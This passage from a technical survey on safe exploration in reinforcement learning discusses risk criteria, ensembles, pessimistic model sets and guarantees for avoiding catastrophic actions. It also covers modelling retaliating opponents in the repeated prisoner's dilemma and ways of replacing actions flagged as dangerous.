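A risk criterion can apply to chance within each model, to disagreement between models, or to both. Suppose the robot can also reach its goal along a ledge. Models A and B agree that each time the robot crosses the ledge, it has a 10% chance of falling into the pit, for a return of −50, and a 90% chance of a return of 20. The first crossing of the ledge is as dangerous as the first crossing of the shortcut, but the danger comes from chance rather than from not knowing which model is right.

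| Rule | Shortcut | Ledge | Routes the robot accepts over the known path's 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average within and between models | 13 | 13 | Both |
| CVaR at α = 0.5 within each model, then average | 13 | 6 | Shortcut only |
| Average within each model, then worst model | −50 | 13 | Ledge only |
| CVaR at α = 0.5 within each model, then worst model | −50 | 6 | Neither |

Caution within each model does not affect the shortcut's value, because each model predicts a single certain outcome for it. The models agree about the ledge, so caution between models leaves its value unchanged. If the robot instead pools all the predicted outcomes before applying CVaR, both routes are worth 6, and it refuses both.

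Löhr and colleagues argue that safety under ignorance requires both kinds of caution, and they give each its own setting. A designer may still have reason to choose only one. For example, a designer who accepts a well-measured 10% risk but not an unmeasured one would want the third rule.

### Early tests with neural networks

*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) tested whether agents could avoid a known danger in new environments. Each environment was a 5 × 5 grid with one lava square and one goal. A standard deep Q-network still walked into lava on new grids after training on 1,000 others. Kenton and colleagues compared it with an average of nine such networks, which do not simulate the environment. They also trained a classifier to predict whether an action would lead straight into lava, in which case the agent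 tried its next-best action. Both changes reduced catastrophes, but with more than 100 training grids the classifier also made the agent solve fewer new grids, possibly because it blocked too many safe moves.

Similar methods, using an ensemble of five agents, did not significantly reduce catastrophes in CoinRun, a platform game with lava pits. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because the agent jumps several steps before it lands in lava and can't change course in mid-air, whereas in the grid the fatal action is one step from the lava. For agents trained on ten levels, the spread of the five agents' value estimates helped predict a catastrophe one step ahead. It helped less at ten steps ahead or after training on more levels. Once the agent is in mid-air, a warning is useful only if someone else can intervene.

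*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method called CARL that comes closer to the full screening procedure. The agent first trains an ensemble of models in varied simulated environments where crashes do no harm. In a new environment, it uses the ensemble to simulate many sequences of actions, takes the first action of the best one, and plans again. It also keeps training the ensemble on what happens.

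CARL has two versions. One scores a sequence by the worst half of its predicted returns, which gives the same ranking as CVaR at α = 0.5. The other subtracts a penalty at each step, proportional to the share of networks whose predicted probability of catastrophe exceeds a set level. If that level were 50%, a step at which every network predicted a 40% chance of catastrophe would add nothing to the penalty.

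In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the version that predicted catastrophes directly did better overall than the version that treated low predicted return as a sign of danger. For a driving task, they trained the ensemble on cars up to 0.1 units wide and tested it on a car 0.2 units wide. Only the catastrophe version completed the turn, by driving slowly and swinging wide. On a simulated running robot with a disabled front foot, it earned a reward of about 1,400, compared with 750 for the return-based version and nearly 1,200 for ordinary planning with the same kind of ensemble. The return-based version also dropped the balls more often in a task with a robotic hand.

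Caution did not always prevent harm. In a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, nearly every method failed in every trial once the pole was about twice as long as the longest in training. CARL delayed the failures, which Zhang and colleagues count as a benefit, but a delay is much less useful when the first failure breaks the machine.

### A shortcut that is better on average

Löhr and colleagues ran a newer experiment that separates the two kinds of caution. A simulated car uses recorded data to plan a route across a 100 × 120 grid. The shortcut takes 91 steps and crosses twelve hazard squares, each with a 1.2% chance of a crash, so a car taking it crashes 13.5% of the time. The safe detour takes 136 steps. The reward is −1 for each step, −40 for a crash and 300 for reaching the goal. The shortcut therefore has the higher expected return, 169.4 compared with 164 for the detour.

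Löhr and colleagues varied the number of observations of each hazard square from 1 to 400, using the same number for every square. They compared three agents over 30 random datasets, with 1,000 drives for each. The two cautious agents used CVaR at α = 0.1.

| Agent | Up to 67 observations | 90 observations | 167 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return under the best estimate | Shortcut | Shortcut | Shortcut |
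| CVaR under the best estimate | Shortcut | Shortcut in 73% of datasets | Detour |
| CVaR with the credal set | Detour | Detour | Detour |

The agent in the second row uses a risk-averse criterion, CVaR, but has to estimate where crashes happen. If a square has no recorded crashes, the agent's best estimate of the risk there is exactly zero, and CVaR adds no penalty because the CVaR of a certain success equals its average. Even after 67 observations, a hazard square has a 45% chance of having no recorded crashes, so the agent can probably find a route across with an estimated risk of zero. With the credal set, the highest plausible risk for a square with no recorded crashes is 2.8%, which compounds to 29% over twelve such squares.

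Caution within the model matters when data is plentiful. The credal set then shrinks to the true crash probability, and an agent that maximised expected return in the worst model would go back to the shortcut. The CVaR agent still avoids it because a 13.5% crash rate is too high under its criterion, even when the rate is known precisely. It gives up 5.4 points per drive, about 3%, to avoid all the crashes. On a smaller map, where the shortcut led to a crash 27% of the time, the credal agent also never crashed, but it gave up 6.4 points out of 20.4.

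The result depends on how well the agent knows the detour. Löhr and colleagues gave it 10,000 observations of every ordinary square, which kept the detour's worst plausible crash rate at 2.5%. With only 67 observations of each square, the same formula would give 98%, making the detour look far worse than the shortcut. Small uncertainties about many squares add up over a long route, so this kind of caution works only if the agent knows at least one route very well.

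### Guarantees for an ideal agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020) prove in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that enough caution about which model is true can protect an agent even from dangers nobody has listed. Their agent selects models in order of posterior probability until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold q. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected return across these models. It sometimes lets a mentor, such as a human, choose the action instead.

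Suppose nobody has ever entered the shortcut. One of the agent's models matches the real environment exactly until someone enters it, and then predicts zero reward forever. Rewards in this setting are never negative, so this is the worst possible future. Past observations can't provide evidence against this model relative to the true one, because both have made the same predictions so far. If q is high enough, the model stays in the set, and entering the shortcut has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore does something else or lets the mentor decide.

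The argument works for any event that has never happened, as long as the agent's models are complex enough to describe it. The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − q)/(c × w)

where w is the prior probability of the true model and c is the prior probability of the pessimistic copy divided by w. If w is 0.1 and c is 0.01, a 95% guarantee requires q to be at least 99.995%. At q = 95%, the formula gives a negative number and so guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, which can raise the agent's belief in the true model before it acts alone. With w close to 1, q still has to be about 99.95%.

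They also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of asking for help shrinks to zero. The agent can outperform a mentor who picks between two actions by flipping a coin, for example, because it learns to favour the action that yields more reward. But the theorem covers beneficial events as well as harmful ones, so the agent probably won't be the first to discover a good shortcut either.

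Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply similar reasoning to the probability of harm. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The committee's highest estimate of harm can never be below the correct member's, even if that member is in the minority and would lose a majority vote.

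Real theories are not equally plausible, so Bengio and colleagues derive two ways of choosing a cautious one. If the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the agent can pick the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. After enough data, the true probability of harm is no higher than this theory predicts. At the fork, the product is 0 for model A and 0.1 for model B, so the robot uses model B and does not cross.

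The other rule also works when the agent's choices affect what it observes, as they do in reinforcement learning. It ranks theories from most to least probable and keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction s of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The agent then uses the highest harm that any of the kept theories predicts as its bound. If s is below 0.05 times the true theory's prior probability, there is at least a 95% chance that the true theory always stays in the set, in which case the bound always holds.

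Bengio and colleagues tested both rules on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that explodes if a payout is too high. The agent considered 1,024 equally likely descriptions of the payouts. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 pulls and compared the rules with plain averaging over the posterior. The agent rarely rejected an arm and often set off an explosion when s was near 1, but rejected almost every arm and earned little when s was near 0. At values in between, the rules performed similarly to averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

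The experiment therefore does not show that the cautious rule beats averaging in practice. With 1,024 equally likely theories, a 95% guarantee requires s below about 0.00005, and the theorem gives no guarantee once s exceeds about 0.001. For arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, large values of s usually led to underestimates of the danger.

### When every model makes the same mistake

Disagreement between models reveals ignorance only if they make different mistakes. Networks that learn from the same data can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and Löhr and colleagues found signs of this in image classification. They trained networks on pictures of blood cells and tested them on increasingly corrupted ones. Accuracy fell sharply, but the credal sets from existing methods, most of which use ensembles, barely widened. When they showed the networks breast scans, one ensemble method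 was more uncertain about the scan than about a blood cell in only 2.5% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Their remedy is to compare each new input directly with the training data and widen the set if few training examples are similar. This method was more uncertain about the breast scan in 98.3% of comparisons. As they acknowledge, it still relies on a network to determine which inputs are similar. The results also concern images, not predictions of what an action will do.

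CARL deals with the problem by training its networks in many different environments, where the same action can have different outcomes. This works best if the new environment resembles at least some of those used in training. A planner can also make the models' shared errors worse, because its search for actions that look safe may select those whose danger every model underestimates. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem.

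### When the true model is missing

All the guarantees assume that the set of models contains the true one. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) calls an uncertain model well calibrated if the results it allows for always include the real one. With such a model, if every result it allows for is safe, the real result is safe too. Without this property, the agent can check every result the model allows for and still miss the real one.

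For example, suppose the shortcut crosses a frozen pond that will hold the robot until spring, but all the robot's models treat the ground as permanent. Each safe crossing in winter strengthens its belief in model A. Bengio and colleagues note that when the true theory is not among those considered and observations are independent, belief concentrates on the theories that come closest to predicting the data. Those theories may still be badly wrong about harms absent from the data.

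Cohen and Hutter suggest considering every environment a computer could simulate. This makes it easy to accept the assumption that the true environment is among the models, but it makes the calculation intractable. Engineers more often leave a safety margin. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes tube-based predictive control, in which a controller plans with one simple model but tightens the safety limits to allow for what the model leaves out. A second controller keeps the real system within a fixed distance of the plan. This guarantees safety without an exact model, but an engineer has to know in advance how large the model's errors can be.

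Data can help to set the margin. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) mentions recalibration, which adjusts a model's uncertainty estimates after training to match its actual errors. However, the agent can measure those errors only where it has data, and it has none for the untried shortcut.

### When the simulation runs too long

A simulated step starts from the state the previous step predicted, so errors accumulate. If a model has a 99% chance of predicting each step correctly and never recovers from a mistake, it has a 37% chance of still being right after 100 steps.

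CARL limits the buildup of prediction errors by planning again after every action, so that each new simulation starts from a real state. Brunke and colleagues explain that predictive control does the same. Another approach is to simulate only where the models are reliable. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses disagreement in an ensemble to identify the states and actions whose outcomes the networks predict accurately enough.

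Neither approach helps if the agent commits to an action before the danger comes within range. In CoinRun, for example, an agent that replans in mid-air cannot undo its jump. Mitta and colleagues tried looking further ahead in a version of Pacman with a single ghost. The ghost caught the agent in 77 of 311 episodes with a two-step forecast and in 68 of 275 with a three-step forecast. Both failure rates are about 25% because they stopped each run when the success rate passed 75%, but the agent with the three-step forecast reached that point in fewer episodes. As they point out, this may be simply because a longer forecast raises every risk estimate, so a stricter risk limit might have had the same effect.

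### When one far-fetched model rules out everything

Suppose the robot adds a third model, to which it assigns a probability of one in a million, in which the known path collapses and returns −50. Both routes then have a worst-case return of −50, so a pure worst-case rule no longer ranks one above the other.

The usual reply is to drop the least plausible models. Under Cohen and Hutter's rule with q at 95%, the robot keeps models A and B and drops the model in which the path collapses. With q at 85%, it also drops model B and so ignores the pit, as it could under Heger's cut-off. The cut-off does not depend on how bad a predicted outcome is, so the designer has to decide how unlikely a disaster must be before the agent may ignore it.

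Weighting harm by plausibility may not solve the problem. If the robot picks the theory with the highest product of probability and harm, it will pick the theory that the path will collapse whenever no other theory predicts harm on that route, even if the product is only one in a million. The robot then treats the harm as certain. In the slot-machine experiment, this rule was about as conservative as the other rule with s near 0. Averaging across theories handles this case better because a theory with a one-in-a-million probability adds only one in a million to the estimated harm.

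Some far-fetched models also remain consistent with any amount of ordinary data. One example is the model in which entering the shortcut ends all reward. This consistency makes the model useful in Cohen and Hutter's proof, but it also hinders harmless exploration. Bengio and colleagues suggest having a mentor demonstrate safe behaviour. If the mentor crosses the shortcut and rewards continue, the data contradict the model and the agent can discard it.

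## Predicting an action's outcome under rival models of an opponent

Unlike a shortcut, which stays the same however often a robot tests it, another agent may remember a test and behave differently from then on. An experiment can therefore change the behaviour that the learner wanted to measure, even in a game with only two moves.

### Three opponents that look alike

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In a single round, defecting earns a higher score whatever the other player does. In the repeated version, the same players play round after round, so each can punish or reward the other's earlier choices.

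Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 faces one of these opponents:

- *Always-cooperate* cooperates whatever happens.
- *Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move.
- *Grim trigger* cooperates until the agent defects once, then defects forever.

All three models cooperate for as long as the agent does. Even after a thousand rounds of cooperation, the agent's belief about which model is correct would be unchanged, because every model predicted every move correctly. The agent can only tell them apart by defecting, but grim trigger responds to a single defection by defecting forever. The epsilon-greedy agent described earlier would almost certainly set off grim trigger within 100 rounds.

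Steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Defecting in every round is worth 50 against always-cooperate but 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14 against grim trigger, because the agent gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. Against tit-for-tat, the agent can defect once and then return to cooperation. It gets 5 for defecting, 0 in the next round when it cooperates and tit-for-tat retaliates, and 3 per round after that, for a total of 5 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.3. Testing tit-for-tat with one defection therefore lowers the total by only 0.7 compared with steady cooperation.

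Suppose an agent defects in round one against an opponent that could be playing always-cooperate, tit-for-tat or grim trigger. Because both players move at once, the agent has to cooperate in round two before it sees whether the opponent retaliates. If the opponent cooperates in round two, it must be playing always-cooperate, and the agent can defect from then on. If the opponent retaliates, the agent has to cooperate again in round three, because tit-for-tat and grim trigger do not differ until then.

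| Plan | Always-cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in every round | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Defect in every round | 50 | 14 | 14 |
| Defect once, then offer peace | 48.2 | 29.3 | 12.3 |

### When a test is worth its cost

If the opponent is either always-cooperate, with probability p, or grim trigger, the agent has no reason to cooperate again after its first defection and should keep defecting. Defecting from the start has an expected return of 50p + 14(1 − p), which exceeds the 30 from cooperating throughout when p is above 4/9. Waiting does not help, because cooperating gives no evidence about which type the opponent is. The table gives the lowest p at which each criterion favours a test, using the better of the two plans that include a defection.

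| Criterion | Always-cooperate or grim trigger | Always-cooperate or tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 44% | 4% |
| Entropic at β = 0.02 | 53% | 4% |
| CVaR at α = 0.5 | 72% | 52% |
| Worst case | Never | Never |

Caution makes sense against grim trigger, where a wrong guess loses the agent 16 points, but CVaR looks too cautious against tit-for-tat. If the two opponents are equally likely, the worst half of the outcomes all come from tit-for-tat, so the agent turns down an even chance of gaining 18.2 points to avoid losing 0.7. Under the entropic criterion, which accounts for the size of both amounts, the agent accepts the gamble.

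Many opponents are less forgiving than tit-for-tat but more forgiving than grim trigger. *Online Multiagent Learning against Memory Bounded Adversaries* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2008) uses one called Godfather-strict, which punishes the agent if it defected in any of the last k rounds. With k = 1 this is tit-for-tat. To make peace, the agent must cooperate through k rounds of punishment, so the value of a single defection falls as k grows, from 26.9 at k = 2 to 20.9 at k = 5 and 14.4 at k = 10. At k = 11 it is 13.5, less than the 14 the agent would get by defecting forever, so the agent gains nothing from being able to make peace.

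A more patient agent would wait out the punishment. With a discount factor of 0.99, steady cooperation is worth 300, while defecting once is worth 271 if the opponent forgives after eleven rounds and 104 if it never does.

A more patient agent is also less willing to test a possible grim trigger. At a discount factor of 0.9, it should defect if the probability of grim trigger is below 56%, but at 0.99 the threshold falls to 50.5%. At 0.5, the agent loses nothing overall by defecting against grim trigger, because the extra 2 points now make up for all the later losses. At the fork, a longer horizon instead made the robot more willing to explore, because it had to give up some safety now for rewards later, whereas defecting brings the reward now and the punishment later.

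### Modelling the opponent as an automaton

To predict retaliation, an agent needs models in which the opponent's next move depends on earlier moves. *Learning Models of Intelligent Agents* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1996) represents strategies as finite automata. An automaton is a set of states, each with a move attached, and arrows that show which state follows each move by the other player. Always-cooperate needs only one state. Tit-for-tat needs two, a friendly one and a hostile one, and the agent's last move determines which is active. Grim trigger has the same two states but no arrow back to the friendly one, so an opponent playing it never leaves the hostile state.

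Carmel and Markovitch showed how to find the best strategy against a given automaton and how to infer an automaton from the opponent's behaviour. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, explain that the inference method compares each new move with the current model. If the model predicted a different move, the method revises the model, for example by adding states and transitions, and looks for the smallest automaton that fits all the observations. This learning task is NP-complete in general, even if an approximate automaton will do.

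Preferring the smallest automaton is dangerous here, though it is a reasonable way to avoid inventing structure. After any number of rounds of mutual cooperation, the smallest automaton that fits is always-cooperate. An agent that acted on this model alone would defect, expecting 50, but would get 14 if the opponent were grim trigger.

In *How to explore your opponent's strategy (almost) optimally* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1998), the agent instead holds a mixed opponent model, a belief over several models that fit the opponent's past behaviour. It looks ahead and evaluates each action by its long-run contribution to both expected utility and knowledge of the opponent. In the example above, the agent computes the returns from defecting under each model, 50 and 14, and weights them by its belief. The average is 28.4 at p = 0.4, so the agent cooperates, and 32 at p = 0.5, so it defects.

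This method detects dangerous actions by predicting their outcomes under each model of the opponent, but it has no risk-sensitive criterion. The lookahead maximises expected utility, so it weights the losses predicted under grim trigger only by that model's probability. At p = 0.5, the agent accepts a 50% chance of losing 16 points for a 50% chance of gaining 20. A designer who wanted more caution could keep the mixed model and apply CVaR or the entropic criterion to the predicted returns.

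Carmel and Markovitch tested their methods on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1997) reports that an agent that learned models of its rivals outperformed both non-adaptive agents and agents that used reinforcement learning. Adding exploration improved its performance significantly. In the 1998 experiments, exploration based on lookahead did better than other exploration methods. These results support modelling opponents and planning how to test them, but a higher payoff does not rule out an occasional permanent breakdown in cooperation.

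Lookahead can also make an agent explore too little. *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* describes an agent that plans ahead using a weighted mixture of possible opponents. One version, which looked nine rounds ahead, never learned to cooperate with 2-tit-for-tat, an opponent that cooperates only after two cooperative moves in a row. Since defecting gives a fairly high reward, the agent has to look far enough ahead for the gains from later cooperation to make up for what it loses by cooperating first. It must look further still if it assigns a low probability to an opponent that would reciprocate. Each round has four possible combinations of moves, so a nine-round plan already covers 4⁹, or 262,144, sequences.

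### Weighing what an action teaches against what it provokes

*Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Chalkiadakis and Boutilier, 2003) extended the mixed model to agents that do not know the rules of the game either. The agent has beliefs about both the environment and the other agents' strategies. An action can therefore earn an immediate reward, teach the agent about the environment and the other agents, and change how the others behave later. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator earns 2 extra points and reveals something about the opponent, but may also lead the opponent to retaliate. Ordinary single-agent exploration methods leave out this effect on other agents' later behavior.

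An exact calculation would have to plan over every belief the agent might hold, which is usually infeasible. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier therefore tested two approximations. One plans a single step ahead and assumes that beliefs stay fixed afterwards. The other adds a bonus to each action's expected value for how much the agent would gain, on average, from learning the action's true value.

The bonus can mislead an agent facing an unforgiving opponent. If always-cooperate has a probability of 1/3, defecting is worth 26 on average, less than the 30 for cooperating. Learning that the opponent is always-cooperate would gain the agent 20 points, so the bonus for defecting is 20/3, or 6.7. This raises the value of defecting to 32.7, and the agent defects. The bonus counts the benefit of exploiting always-cooperate twice, since the average of 26 already includes it. The agent therefore starts testing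 the opponent when always-cooperate has a probability of 29% instead of 44%. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier warn more generally that the bonus assumes a single action reveals its true value, which no action comes close to doing.

Their experiments used games in which both players receive the same reward, so retaliation is not a concern, but the players can lose points if they fail to coordinate. In the penalty game, each player chooses left, middle or right. They both get 10 if they match on left or on right, 2 if they match on middle, and a penalty k if one chooses left and the other right. All other combinations give 0. With k = −20 and a partner who chooses at random, left and right each average −3.3, while middle averages 0.7. An agent that avoids the penalty therefore tends to choose middle and settle for 2 points.

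Several earlier methods assume that the partner will do its part to reach the best outcome, and keep exploring until it does. With k = −20 and a discount factor of 0.95, these methods reached a 10-point outcome in nearly all of their 30 runs. The agents with the bonus reached one in 25 runs and those with one-step lookahead in only 14, yet both collected more discounted reward because they lost less reward while exploring. With k = −100, even agents with accurate knowledge of the possible rewards usually settled on the 2-point outcome, in 22 runs with lookahead and 23 with the bonus. They still did much better than the methods that kept trying for 10 points.

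The Bayesian agents did not always perform best. At a discount factor of 0.75, WoLF-PHC, a general algorithm with no special method for finding the best outcome, did better than the agents with the bonus. In another game, the agents with the bonus found the best policy in 7 of 30 runs at a discount factor of 0.99 and in 3 at 0.75. The agents maximise expected discounted reward in both cases, and the lower discount factor makes later benefits count for less, though Chalkiadakis and Boutilier describe this as increased risk aversion.

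The agents in these experiments also used a very simple model of their partner, called fictitious play, which assumes that it will choose each move as often as it has in the past. This model cannot represent retaliation, because its prediction doesn't depend on what the agent does. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that modelled its opponent this way would always defect, since defection yields a higher reward than cooperation against any fixed frequency of moves. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier's theory allows for strategies with memory, but they left open how to develop realistic models that are practical to compute.

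### What a payoff guarantee protects

No learning method can do as well as possible against both always-cooperate and grim trigger. Chakraborty and Stone point out that a learner has to defect to tell them apart, and grim trigger never cooperates again after a defection. Kosoy's two environments with a trap have the same structure. With the payoffs used here, a learner that never defects misses 20 points against always-cooperate, and one that defects at once loses 16 against grim trigger. A learner can balance these losses by choosing at random when to defect, but it still has an expected loss of at least 8.9 points against one or both opponents.

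For other opponents, Chakraborty and Stone propose an algorithm called LoE-AIM. If an opponent's move depends only on the last k rounds, the learner can treat those rounds as the state of a Markov decision process. In the prisoner's dilemma there are 4ᵏ such states, or 1,024 for k = 5. LoE-AIM assumes that the opponent will make the best move for the learner in any state not yet observed. R-max makes a similar optimistic assumption about unfamiliar actions. In their experiments, LoE-AIM usually found the best strategy without being told which opponent it faced.

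The proof that LoE-AIM finds the best strategy requires that the learner can eventually get from any state to any other. An opponent playing grim trigger violates this requirement, even though it needs to remember only one round. It cooperates if both players cooperated in the last round and defects otherwise, so once it has defected, it never cooperates again. LoE-AIM then settles on the best strategy given what it has learned, which is to keep defecting. LoE-AIM is also likely to provoke the opponent's defection, because it is optimistic about states it hasn't observed.

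Chakraborty and Stone's remedy is to learn from a series of opponents. If an agent meets many opponents who use the same strategy, it can test one of them and apply the result to the rest. Suppose it will play a game of the kind above against each of ten opponents, and either all of them always cooperate or all play grim trigger. Testing the first opponent raises the agent's expected total if the probability that they always cooperate is above 7%. With a single opponent, the threshold is 44%. The method fails if the opponents warn each other.

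A different kind of guarantee limits how badly the agent can do against an opponent it cannot model. Chakraborty and Stone use three criteria that Powers and Shoham proposed. The learner should come close to the best response against a chosen class of opponents, reach a good equilibrium against a copy of itself, and earn close to its *safety value* against everyone else. The safety value is the highest average payoff that a player can guarantee whatever the other player does.

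In the prisoner's dilemma the safety value is 1 per round, or 10 over the whole game, because a player who always defects never gets less. An agent that sets off grim trigger gets 14, which satisfies the guarantee even though it is 16 points less than the agent would have got by cooperating. The guarantee protects the agent against exploitation but not against provoking retaliation. A designer who wants to preserve cooperation needs a higher floor, such as 30 minus a small allowance for tests. No strategy can guarantee that against every opponent, so the designer has to specify which opponents the floor applies to.

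The safety value is more useful in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. An agent can return to its equilibrium strategy at any time, and from then on its average payoff cannot fall below the safety value, whatever the opponent remembers of earlier rounds. Albrecht and Stone write that early chess programs planned for a perfect opponent, until researchers recognised that exploiting real players' weaknesses could do better. They also describe a method by Ganzfried and Sandholm for games such as poker, in which the agent first assumes that its opponent plays an equilibrium strategy, then gradually shifts this model towards the moves it observes. Starting from equilibrium gives the agent a sensible model before it has much data, but does not by itself limit how much the agent can lose later by exploiting a model that may be wrong.

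An agent can limit its loss from a wrong prediction by mixing its response to that prediction with the equilibrium strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, choosing each move a third of the time guarantees an average of 0. Suppose the agent predicts that its opponent will play rock half the time and each other move a quarter of the time. Always playing paper would then gain 0.25 points per round on average, but the opponent could switch to scissors and win every round. If the agent instead plays paper with probability w and the equilibrium strategy otherwise, it gains an average of 0.25w per round if the prediction is right and loses at most w on average if it is wrong. With w = 0.2, the agent risks an average loss of 0.2 per round for an average gain of 0.05.

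An agent can also exploit its opponent without giving up its overall guarantee if it risks only what it has gained from the opponent's mistakes. Suppose the opponent has a fourth move that loses 3 points to everything, and uses it once. The agent can then play paper for three rounds, losing at most 1 point in each, and still have an expected total of at least 0. Gains from lucky wins don't count. If the agent gambled whenever it was ahead, a clever opponent could win back some of its lucky gains while its unlucky losses remained, so its expected total could be negative. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors the opponent can't make such mistakes, because the equilibrium strategy earns an average of 0 against every move.

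### Opponents outside the model set

The prisoner's dilemma calculation with always-cooperate and grim trigger fails if the opponent is neither. Suppose the opponent forgives one defection but punishes a second one forever. The agent believes that always-cooperate is likely enough to justify a test, so it defects in rounds one and two. The opponent still cooperates in round two, which makes the agent certain that it faces always-cooperate. Then the punishment starts, and the agent gets 17.6 instead of the 32 it could have had by defecting once and cooperating from then on. Both of its models assign zero probability to this delayed punishment, so the agent discovers that they are wrong only after triggering it.

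Albrecht and Stone note that beliefs over a fixed set of opponent types cannot show that the set itself is wrong. Those beliefs only compare the types with each other. Suppose one type cooperates at random 90% of the time and another 80%, while the real opponent cooperates in 50 of 100 rounds. That result is about three trillion times more likely under the 80% type than under the 90% type. An agent that initially considered the two equally likely is now almost certain of the 80% type, even though that type would defect 20 times on average, with a standard deviation of 4, and the opponent defected 50 times.

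An agent can catch this error by checking that its preferred model predicts the data well, and not only better than the rival models do. But if the agent has never defected, a model in which the opponent always cooperates passes this check perfectly, even when the opponent is playing grim trigger.

An agent can sometimes use data from other encounters to learn how an opponent retaliates without provoking it. Albrecht and Stone describe methods that train a classifier on recorded interactions before the agent meets its opponent. The records can help if they show how the same opponent treated someone else who defected, but the agent still has to assume that the opponent treats everyone alike.

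Adding models also increases the number of distributions the agent may need. If a model's prediction depends on the last n observations, each with m possible values, it may need mⁿ separate distributions. Using only recent rounds keeps this number small but can omit an event that still affects the opponent's behavior. For example, a model based only on the agent's last five moves can't represent an opponent that still punishes a defection from six rounds ago.

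### Opponents that learn

An opponent may also be learning about the agent. LoE-AIM can handle some of these opponents, including those that respond to how often the agent played each move over a fixed number of recent rounds. Chakraborty and Stone did not design it for opponents whose behaviour depends on the entire history, such as those that use Q-learning or fictitious play with unlimited memory.

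An agent's exploration can teach another player that is learning. Suppose a partner in the penalty game has seen the agent choose middle ten times, and responds to how often the agent has made each move. If the agent now chooses left three times, it earns 0 instead of 2 each time and loses 6 points in total. The partner has then seen three lefts and ten middles. Because matching on left earns five times as much as matching on middle, the partner switches to left, and both players get 10 points per round instead of 2. An agent that assumed its partner's behaviour was fixed would predict only the 6-point loss. Against a hostile learner, the agent's experiments reveal information that the opponent can use.

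If the opponent may change, old observations also lose value. Some methods that Albrecht and Stone describe therefore give recent moves more weight. If the weight shrinks by 5% per round, an observation from 50 rounds ago keeps about 8% of its original weight. The agent may then have to test again whether the opponent tolerates defection, repeating a risk that it could have taken just once against a fixed opponent.

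Suppose an opponent tolerates defection at first but has a 5% chance, after each defection, of permanently losing patience. With a discount factor of 0.9, defecting in every round has an expected return of 37.6, compared with 30 for cooperating, although the opponent has a 92% chance of losing patience within 50 rounds. An agent that maximises expected return would keep defecting even if its model of the opponent were perfect, because discounting makes the early gains outweigh the later punishment.

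## Choosing what the agent does instead

An agent that flags an action as dangerous still has to choose what to do instead. The robot at the fork can easily take the known path. A robot already halfway along the shortcut may have no known path to take, and a surgical robot cannot simply stop in the middle of an operation.

### What the agent has to know beforehand

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) describes the basic obstacle, which is that an agent has to learn which actions are catastrophic without trying them. Kosoy showed, using two environments with a trap, that an agent can't do this without outside knowledge. Every replacement for a flagged action therefore relies on something the agent did not learn by trial and error.

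| Replacement | Outside knowledge it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run a cheaper test | A harmless test whose result depends on which model is correct | The price of the test |
| Switch to a fallback policy | A policy that is safe from wherever the agent switches | Reward lost while the fallback is in control |
| Correct or block the action | A description of the danger and of how actions affect it | Harmless actions blocked when the model is vague |
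| Abstain | Assurance that doing nothing is safe | No reward and no information |
| Ask a person | A competent mentor, and similarity between situations | The mentor's time |
| Expand from safe ground | A safe start, and danger that changes gradually | Slow progress, and no way across an unsafe gap |

### Running a cheaper test

Suppose the robot at the fork can lower a camera over the edge of the shortcut, which reduces its return by 1. The picture shows whether model A or model B is correct. If the robot sees no pit, it crosses and gets a return of 19. If it sees a pit, it takes the known path and gets 9. The expected return is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 18.

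| Choice | Under model A | Under model B | Expected return | CVaR at α = 0.5 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known path | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Shortcut | 20 | −50 | 13 | 6 | −50 |
| Test, then choose | 19 | 9 | 18 | 17 | 9 |

The robot prefers the test even without a risk-sensitive criterion. Expected return and CVaR rank the shortcut differently, but both rank the test first. Under the entropic criterion, the robot refuses the test only if β is above about 2.3, roughly 200 times the value at which it refuses the shortcut. The exception is the worst-case criterion, under which the robot refuses the test however small the penalty for testing, because it might incur the penalty and still have to take the known path.

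A perfect test would raise the robot's expected return by 6 if it were free, so a robot that maximises expected return should give up as much as 6 units of return to get one. A less reliable test can still be worthwhile. If the camera misses the pit one time in five, the expected return falls from 18 to 16.8. After a clear picture, the probability the robot assigns to model B drops from 10% to 2.2%, so a designer who allows a 5% risk could now let it cross. Taking more pictures helps only if the camera's mistakes are independent, which they are not when a shadow hides the pit in every picture.

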